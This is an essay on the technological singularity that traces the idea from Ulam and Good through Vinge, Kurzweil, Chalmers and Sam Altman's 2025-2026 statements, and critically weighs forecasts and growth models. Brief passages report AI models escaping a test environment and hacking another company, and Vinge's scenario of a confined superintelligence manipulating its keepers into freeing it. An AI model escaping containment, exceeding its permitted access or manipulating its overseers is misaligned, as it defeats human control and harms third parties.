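# The Technological Singularity: Will Machines Surpass Human Intelligence, and Should Anyone Want Them To?

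## What the singularity claim says and who has made it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point after which machine-driven change goes beyond human understanding or control. In the usual account, engineers build a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds the best humans at practically all intellectual work. That machine then designs further machines, and events become too fast or too strange for anyone to follow. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s, mostly for one another. By 2026, the heads of large AI companies were using the word to describe the present.

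Whether the singularity will happen and whether it would be good are separate questions. Many people answer yes to both, so it is easy to mistake an argument that it will happen for an argument that it should be welcomed. The writers who developed the idea were often more careful to separate the two, and they used the word "singularity" to mean different things.

### From an obituary to a bestseller

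The word "singularity" first appears in connection with technological progress in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Von Neumann was a Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory and helped design early electronic computers. Ulam, his friend, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made in how people live. The trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

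Later authors credit the word to von Neumann, but Ulam does not say which of the two men chose it, and he does not mention thinking machines. Just before this, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about abstract science. The remark about a singularity seems to continue that concern with what happens to human interests when technology changes this quickly. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term in complex analysis for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Both men would have known the term, but it is unclear how seriously they meant the comparison.

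The part of the singularity claim about thinking machines came from I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the cost, one could probably then build the equivalent of a human baby, and for a little more, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it for a larger and more economical design. By "explosive" he meant far faster than anything that had yet happened in science. His guess for the date was 1978.

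The best-known version of the claim is in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist by the end of the twentieth century. It would be the last invention that people need ever make, he added, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

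A Gizmodo article points out that people who quote the passage tend to leave out this proviso. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, where Good says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In the proviso, Good asks only that the machine be willing to explain how to control it, not that people already know how. They would therefore have to trust the machine's advice on the subject where a mistake would be most dangerous.

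Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the singularity its name. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine Omni as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". There he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the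 human brain.

Vinge expected a break, rather than merely faster progress, because of an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try things out in the world. Humans can run "what ifs" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. By this analogy, minds that ran such simulations much faster still would surpass us roughly as we surpass animals. The analogy is suggestive, but a single past case cannot show how large the next gap would be.

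Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of new technology that nobody properly absorbed. In his view, Good had understood that machine intelligence could run away but had missed a consequence, which was that a machine of the sort Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

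Vinge drew on an account of steady progress in hardware by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected supercomputers with human-level intelligence by 2010, and ten years later he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the idea of the singularity in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His case rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. He uses it to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, and he kept both dates in the 2024 book.

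Good's dates have passed, Moravec had to change his, and Vinge's window has about four years left. Good's argument would be just as sound, or unsound, if the machine arrived a century late, so a missed date does not refute the mechanism. It does show that the mechanism is little help in predicting when the machine will arrive. Vinge knew this, and he gave his own dates because, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out, AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years predicting the same thing within the next thirty.

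### Three claims that share the name

By the 2000s, people debating the singularity were often arguing about different things. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest "core" claim and an ambitious "strong" one.

*Accelerating change* is the view that technological progress speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, so people who extrapolate linearly from the past expect too little change. In its strong form, the view is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict the dates of future inventions fairly precisely. Yudkowsky classed Kurzweil as a proponent of this view.

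The core claim of Vinge's school, the *event horizon*, is that minds smarter than ours will produce a future different in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because you would have to be as smart as a smarter mind to know what it will do. In Yudkowsky's example, you must play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to predict where it will move. Vinge told an interviewer in Wired's *Singular Visionary* that he had picked the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". That looks too strong even in the chess example, because a weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still predict with great confidence who will win.

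Good proposed the idea of an *intelligence explosion*. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement leading on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the machines reach superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the three core claims support one another while the three strong claims conflict. Suppose someone predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the long-running trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, past the arrival of superhuman machines. If Vinge is right, no such prediction is possible, and if the strong version of the intelligence explosion claim is right, progress will have outpaced the old trend long before then. People often cite Kurzweil and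 Vinge together as authorities for "the singularity", but they cannot both be right about whether such predictions are possible.

In mathematics, a quantity such as 1/(*T* − *t*) has a singularity at the date *T* because it grows without bound as *t* approaches *T*. Exponential growth has no such point, since a quantity that doubles at a fixed interval, such as 2 to the power *t*, becomes enormous but is finite on every date. A technological singularity therefore requires either growth faster than exponential or a different kind of break, such as one in people's ability to understand what is going on.

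In *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project, Amnon Eden argued that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has three ingredients: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computing power per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point in history that people cannot see past, much as they cannot see past a black hole's event horizon, the boundary from behind which no light escapes. Superintelligence is intelligence so great that measures like IQ become meaningless.

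Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence make a very useful list of ingredients, but some people accept only part of it. Ulam's sentence includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. Good's argument does not require a history of acceleration, and would work equally well if technology had not advanced for a century before somebody built the machine. Eden's report also includes the physicist Eric Chaisson, who measures the development of galaxies, living things and aeroplanes by roughly how much energy flows through each gram of a system per second. Chaisson accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence as the next step, but he rejects discontinuity because he denies that this step matters more than earlier appearances of complex systems.

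Which of these claims a person combines affects what counts as evidence for or against their position. A steady fall in the cost of computing supports acceleration but has very little bearing on whether a machine could start an explosion. Showing that forecasts about superhuman minds are worthless would, if anything, support Vinge's position and weaken Kurzweil's.

### Expecting the singularity and wanting it

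Eden also noticed that writers use the word for two different scenarios. In one, artificial minds overtake humans, which writers usually describe with dread. In the other, humans amplify their own intelligence and overcome disease and ageing, and the tone is usually hopeful. But the scenario alone does not determine whether the outcome would be good. Vinge, for example, distrusted the hopeful version. In the magazine text of his essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he warned that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and suggested that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

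From the start, Good treated whether the explosion would happen separately from whether it would benefit humanity. He was confident about the first and hopeful, but uncertain, about the second. In 1959 he wrote that the explosion would "clearly" occur, and that whether it led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and in his 1965 paper Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine must be worth far more, "although the sign is uncertain". He proposed a value of one megakeynes, or a million Keyneses, because the machine would give humanity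 a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but he immediately added that it might instead make the human race redundant.

Vinge was about as confident but much less happy about the prospect. He argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also thought it hopeless to try to confine a superintelligent machine. He compared it to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, who within a few years of their own time would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set them free. He thought the outcome could be "pretty bad". Humans might die out, and he was not sure that this was the most frightening possibility, since minds much like ours might survive as components in the machinery of greater ones. Even the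 best case, in which people become their own successors and live indefinitely, troubled him. A mind that lives that long has to grow, and he doubted that it would eventually feel much fellowship with the person it had once been. He said he would have been more comfortable regarding all this from a distance of a thousand years instead of twenty.

Kurzweil expects the singularity and looks forward to it. He is a transhumanist, meaning he thinks people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and he expects humans and machines to merge. "There will be no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine", he writes in a passage that the archived Wikipedia article *Technological singularity* quotes. Nobody is replaced in this scenario, which partly explains his optimism. Moravec was also optimistic, but about a harsher outcome. He thought of intelligent machines as humanity's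 offspring, or "mind children", and expected them to leave humans behind.

Singularitarians expect the singularity and think that people should bring it about with care. The movement had two rather different centres. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which ran an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the institute's stated aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University in 2009 to teach leaders to apply "exponential technologies" to the world's great problems. Both camps expected the singularity, and perhaps hoped for it, but they disagreed about how likely it was to go wrong.

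Growth curves and test scores cannot settle that disagreement. Better evidence that the singularity is coming makes the question of whether it would be good more urgent, but doesn't answer it. Someone can also consistently think that a singularity would be wonderful and that it will never happen. Vinge's claim of inevitability does connect the two questions, because if nobody can prevent the singularity, deciding that it would be bad changes only how people prepare for it. But Vinge also wrote that people are the initiators and that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, so there is some freedom to choose the initial conditions. In 2007 he gave a talk on what the world might look like if the singularity did not happen.

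### Sam Altman's singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the most prominent recent user of the word. In January 2025 he posted "near the singularity; unclear which side." In *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June, Altman (2025) wrote that humanity was past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. His evidence was that AI tools had begun to speed up AI research. He called this a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, but granted that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without human help.

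Altman's singularity is gentle because it happens "bit by bit". Progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, he wrote, but it is one smooth curve, and in the 2030s people will still love their families and swim in lakes. In Eden's terms, Altman kept acceleration and superintelligence but dropped discontinuity, which is roughly Chaisson's position, though he used Vinge's term. He also forecast systems that could "figure out novel insights" in 2026, and perhaps robots doing tasks in the real world in 2027. The 2026 forecast came true. By early December of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic, a rival AI company, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Altman wrote as if the horizon had already been crossed, but forecasts made beyond a horizon of Vinge's kind would be worthless, so this success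 is a reason to think that nobody has crossed it.

In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity", which he expected to be "hugely positive", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The loss of control was real but limited, and people detected it and could explain it afterwards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun in 2026, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity in its "foothills".

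Then, on a podcast released on December 6, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Tom Sanders (2026), in Newsweek's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. An eve comes before the event, so the July and December statements cannot both be true unless he changed what he meant by "singularity". The December statement fits the 2025 essay fairly well, unlike the July one, because a traveller who falls into a black hole crosses the event horizon first, perhaps without noticing, and reaches the singularity later.

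Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed, measurable threshold, so whether either of Altman's statements is true depends on which singularity he means. If he means accelerating change along a smooth exponential, no date divides before from after, so "in" and "on the eve" fit equally well and are equally uninformative. Kurzweil's test is whether machine intelligence greatly exceeds the sum of all human brainpower. He holds that earlier advances "will not represent the Singularity", a remark also quoted in *Technological singularity*. By that standard, Altman's July statement was far too early, and his December statement is right only if Kurzweil's date of 2045 is nearly two decades too late.

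Evidence of a prediction horizon would be skilled forecasters doing markedly worse over three years than they used to, because machines beyond their understanding were now driving events. Altman said in December that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. That is not enough to show a horizon, because hardly anyone in 2020 predicted the AI of 2025 either, as he had remarked in the essay. Altman does not seem to believe that forecasting has broken down in this way yet. He called for limits on AI partly so that people could "still understand and make good predictions about the future", and "still" implies that they can now.

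An intelligence explosion would produce clearer signs. Machines would be designing their successors with little human help, and each generation would arrive sooner than the last or improve on it by more. In the December conversation, Altman spoke of when "we push the button on full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, and said his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people was "not super-high". He was describing a step that had not yet been taken, so the July statement was premature in Good's sense. The December statement is a forecast, and it will come true only if the full loop of self-improvement starts soon and then keeps accelerating. The loop could instead start and then stall, if each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

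## The argument from accelerating technology

Kurzweil's case for the singularity does not depend on a machine that redesigns itself. He starts from a trend that anyone can plot, the falling price of computation, and reasons from there to a date. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The computing power that a fixed sum of money buys grows exponentially.
2. The growth survives changes of hardware, so it will continue when any one technology reaches its limit.
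3. Once machines have as much computing power as a human brain, engineers will find the software that gives them human-level intelligence.
4. Therefore human-level AI will exist by 2029, and by 2045 machine intelligence will have outgrown human intelligence so far that the singularity will have happened.

The historical evidence for the first premise is very good. The doubts are about how long the trend will last and whether cheap computing is the same as progress towards intelligence.

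### How Kurzweil built his curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many instructions per second 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century delivered per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. Exponential growth makes a straight line on the logarithmic scale he used, but his points curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and roughly every year by the time he wrote.

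Moore's law describes only the last stretch of this curve. Kurzweil counts five "paradigms", or basic ways of building a computer: the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever progress in one slowed, another replaced it. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to continue the trend.

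He explains this with the law of accelerating returns, for which he gives a simple mathematical model. In it, computing power per dollar is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and they add to that knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. Computing power therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which he calls double exponential growth. But this result depends largely on the assumption that computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge. If each equal gain in computing power took more new knowledge than the one before, the same feedback would produce slower growth. The model fits the twentieth century well, which is some evidence that the assumption held then, but much weaker evidence that it always will.

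To predict when computers would match the brain, Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. He thought errors in the brain estimate hardly mattered, because a thousandfold error amounts to only ten doublings of computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) set the date of the singularity at 2045 and estimated that the machine intelligence created that year would be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

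The book also has a broader chart, which shows turning points in the history of life and technology coming closer and closer together. Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who became one of Kurzweil's main critics, had collected data for it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he gathered fifteen timelines with 302 important events in all, and treated the dates where they clustered as 28 "canonical" milestones, from the big bang to the internet. He admits the data are weak. Only twelve of the timelines were independent, one consisted of his own guesses, and another came without dates, which he filled in himself.

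Using other people's lists stops a theorist from picking only the events that suit his theory, but Modis suspects that the list-makers all share a bias. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so milestones would crowd towards the present even if history had never accelerated. When somebody told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet, he wondered whether anyone would know what Facebook was in a thousand years.

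### Why early growth does not show where it will end

A quantity *X* grows exponentially if its rate of growth is proportional to its size: d*X*/d*t* = *rX*, where *r* is a constant. It then doubles at fixed intervals. It grows logistically if the rate also depends on how far *X* is below a ceiling *M*, so that d*X*/d*t* = *rX*(1 − *X*/*M*). While *X* is tiny compared with *M*, the term in brackets is almost 1 and the two equations are nearly the same. As *X* approaches *M*, that term shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a halt. The resulting curve is shaped like a stretched S. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply roughly this way.

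Suppose a dollar buys one unit of computing power today, and the amount at first doubles every period. In one case there is no ceiling, and in the other the ceiling is 1,000 units.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
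| 14 | 16,384 | 943 |

After five periods the curves differ by only 3%, which would be invisible among the scattered points on a chart of old computers. By the tenth period the exponential is twice as high, and by the fourteenth it is 17 times as high. With a ceiling of a million units, the curves would not differ by 3% until the fifteenth period. Someone with data from only the first five periods could not in practice tell whether the ceiling is a thousand units, a million units, or nonexistent.

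In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) argues that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve. One of his examples is cumulative American oil production, which fits an exponential well from 1859 to 1951 and then falls further and further below it.

Modis also estimates how much growth is left. Kurzweil often writes about the "knee" of an exponential, where growth starts to look explosive. Modis takes the knee to be the point where a process begins to affect society seriously, and argues from several cases that it comes at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. If computing is at its knee, as Kurzweil believes, it can grow only by another factor of 7 to 14, far too little for a singularity.

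This calculation assumes what it needs to show, namely that computing is at the knee of an S-curve. Modis himself points out that an exponential has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the chart's scale changes. His assumption led to forecasts that were too low. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise by less than a factor of eight from its 2012 level before growth stopped. Intel's Poulson processor of that year had about 3 billion transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at about a third of the population, and it is now well over half.

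In reply to the general point about S-curves, Kurzweil agrees that each paradigm follows one but says that the next paradigm then takes over, so overall growth is a "cascade of S-curves", as *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes it. He admits that this growth must stop somewhere, but thinks the physical limits are too distant to matter this century. Four successful transitions are decent evidence for a fifth. The fifth has not gone as he expected, though, since nanotube computers did not replace silicon. Engineers instead kept improving silicon chips and designed some of them to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once.

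Modis answers that a cascade of S-curves usually traces out a larger S-curve, which levels off too. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and the four waves form a single S-curve. In his model, the small curves get shorter as the large one nears its ceiling. Kurzweil claims that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade, and treats this as a sign that progress is taking off. If Modis's model is correct, the shortening could equally be a sign that progress is running out. Both accept that there is a ceiling but disagree about its height, and the growth so far is compatible with a wide range of heights.

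### From computing power to intelligence

Even if the first two premises are true and computing keeps getting cheaper, it does not follow that anyone will know how to make a cheap computer intelligent. Kurzweil accepts this, calling brain-scale hardware a "necessary but not sufficient condition". He has always made a separate argument about software, which critics sometimes overlook.

Kurzweil's favoured route was to copy the brain. He argued that scanners were improving exponentially and that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would be able to map the brain from inside. In 2006 he expected researchers to work out within about twenty years how the brain's several hundred regions operate. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing data with insight, since data about the brain may grow exponentially while understanding of it grows only steadily. Twenty years on,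 researchers have not reverse-engineered the brain in anything like the detail Kurzweil expected, so Linden seems to have been right.

However, Kurzweil had also described another route. Engineers could train large neural networks to understand written language and then have them read "all of the world's literature". He expected computers to be able to read in this sense by the second decade of the century. AI companies later built language models in a similar way, and his timing was not far off. Cheap computing was essential, because companies got much better models by training larger networks on more text. So the third premise looks considerably better than it did in 2005, although for a reason that Kurzweil ranked second.

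This success does not support his brain estimate. A machine that does as many calculations per second as a brain may still be unable to do what a brain does, and a machine that does far fewer could perhaps match a person. The estimate is also too imprecise to test well. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600, does roughly 8 × 10^13 standard calculations per second. Kurzweil's 2001 figures required a few hundred times more for that price. But *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006) gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16 for simulating the brain's functions, and by the lowest figure his forecast was nearly right. Because the forecast is either about right or wrong by a factor of hundreds, depending on the estimate used, it is weak support for the theory behind it.

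It is also unclear what it would mean for a machine to be a thousand or a billion times as intelligent as a person. Kurzweil's curves measure speed and price, and they support claims about intelligence only if intelligence is a quantity that rises with them.

### An exponential has no special point

Kurzweil's double exponential grows faster than an ordinary exponential, but it also has a finite value on every date, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

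Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and former editor of Wired, goes further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post on his blog, The Technium. He argues that an exponential curve looks nearly vertical at whatever point one stops drawing it. If the chart is extended by ten years, the old cliff becomes a gentle slope with a new cliff at the end. Kelly says that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, he would have concluded that the singularity was about to happen.

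Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how quickly coal output was doubling. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, only twenty years earlier than Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

Kurzweil replied to Kelly that an exponential does look "the same everywhere", but that by the singularity he meant something like an event horizon, a stage that is hard to see past because so much changes there, and never a point of infinite growth. The level a curve has reached also matters, even if its shape never changes. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, but later growth at the same rate, from 10 million to 80 million, transformed ordinary life.

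This is a good reply, but if the level is what matters, somebody has to decide which level counts as the singularity, and the curve gives no basis for choosing one. Kurzweil chose the year when new machine intelligence would be a billion times greater than all human intelligence. If he had chosen the year when the two were equal, his own projections would have given a date in the early 2030s.

The milestone charts can't be used to predict the date either. Kelly cites the journalist Kevin Drum, who extended one of them to the present and found that the singularity should already have arrived. Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid" because the chart's time axis is logarithmic, and said such charts show only that change has accelerated. He was wise to reject it, because an exponential that Modis fitted to his own milestones implied that by 2022 a new one, as important as the internet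 or the discovery of DNA's structure, would arrive every six days.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Vinge's window for greater-than-human intelligence closes in 2030. Kurzweil makes a more demanding prediction for 2029, quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, that includes plumbing and nursing. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable", and people could well disagree in 2029 about whether he meant "everything" literally.

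As of late 2026, AI systems outperform the best people at some intellectual tasks but still need people for others. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck, since even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. This bottleneck would not exist if the agents' work did not need checking. Kurzweil and Vinge could both still be right, and three or four more years of progress at the recent pace would take AI a long way. But the work that still needs people may also be the hardest to automate.

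Informed forecasters mostly expect a longer wait. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records of predicting events) about artificial general intelligence (AGI) between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, measured against how well professionals performed in 2025. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

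The question was when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. Because of that assumption, the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. Kurzweil's milestone is stricter, because it seems to include physical work, yet he expects it in 2029, about two decades sooner.

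The panel also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave level 10 an average probability of 11%, which is low but not negligible. Of all their answers, this is probably the closest to a forecast of the singularity.

These forecasters may be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked them to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This one result suggests that the experts may have underestimated progress on the tasks AI is best suited to, but it does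 not show that they are wrong about AGI, which requires competence at every office job.

People who build AI expect far more from it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) noted that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. Of the employees who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Employees know the technology well, and many see it save time every day. In the survey, 59% said that AI cut some task to a quarter of the usual time or less, compared with 26% of the US adults who use AI at work. But employees also chose to work at an AI company, presumably in part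 because they already expected a lot from AI, and many stand to profit if it succeeds.

The two surveys asked about different events, so they don't show that Anthropic's staff expect the same event decades before the experts do. A system could make a Nobel-level discovery in 2028 and still be worse than a good accountant or lawyer at much of their work. Anthropic's staff would then be right, and the panel's date could be too. The figures also measure different things. The panel's 2050 is the middle of a set of dates, each conditional on AGI arriving this century, whereas 91% is the share of people who gave a particular answer. The survey could have produced that share if nine in ten staff thought a discovery only slightly more likely than not, so it doesn't mean that anyone put the probability at 91%.

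## The argument that machines will improve themselves explosively

Good made his argument for an intelligence explosion in a single short paragraph. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, spread that paragraph out into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see what they have to deny. He distinguishes AI at least as intelligent as an average human, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and superintelligence, which he puts at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His argument is:

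1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than any human soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will be superintelligence soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is much weaker than Kurzweil's or Vinge's. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a general loss of interest. If machines tried to design better machines and couldn't, that would make a premise false and would not count as a defeater. Without this restriction, the conclusion would be the trivial claim that superintelligence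 will come unless something stops it.

### From human level to superintelligence

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and people keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, so they should eventually be able to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. Neither is a reason to expect human-level AI soon. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see it within three decades, though he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over one half.

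Whether AI then goes beyond any human depends on how engineers reached human level. People can already reliably produce human-level intelligence by having children, but as Chalmers points out, better sex does not lead to more intelligent babies. Similarly, copying a brain more exactly only brings the copy closer to the original. With machine learning, however, engineers can get a more capable system by improving the learning algorithm or running it for longer. AI companies have kept improving their systems in this way, so the step from human-level AI to AI that surpasses any human is probably the least doubtful in the argument.

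The step to superintelligence comes from Good. Suppose that people build a machine somewhat more intelligent than they are. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, the machine can design a successor that exceeds it by a similar margin, the successor can do the same, and so on. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, a hundred generations multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000, so the series need not go on forever.

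The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the proportionality thesis, and Chalmers acknowledges that it could fail in several ways. More intelligent systems might not be better designers. Intelligence might have a ceiling. Or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation leads to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The machines would then improve forever without ever getting more than about 21% beyond where they started, which is far short of superintelligence. The thesis also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity that can be sensibly measured, although Chalmers thinks the argument could instead use any ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming.

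### How fast a feedback loop grows

Economists and AI forecasters often model the loop with the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*. Here *A* is some measure of the ability of AI systems, *k* sets the pace, and *r* determines how strongly the rate of improvement depends on present ability. Doubling *A* doubles the rate of improvement if *r* is 1, more than doubles it if *r* is larger, and less than doubles it if *r* is smaller. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, with generations of equal length, corresponds to an *r* of about 1.

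Growth depends heavily on *r*. Suppose *A* starts at 2 and *k* = 1, with time in years. After three years, *A* is about 8.5 if *r* = 1/2 and about 40 if *r* = 1, which gives exponential growth. If *r* = 2, *A* reaches 4 after three months and 12 after five months, and it passes every finite number before six months are up. The curve has a vertical asymptote at six months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Such an asymptote occurs whenever *r* is above 1, and only then.

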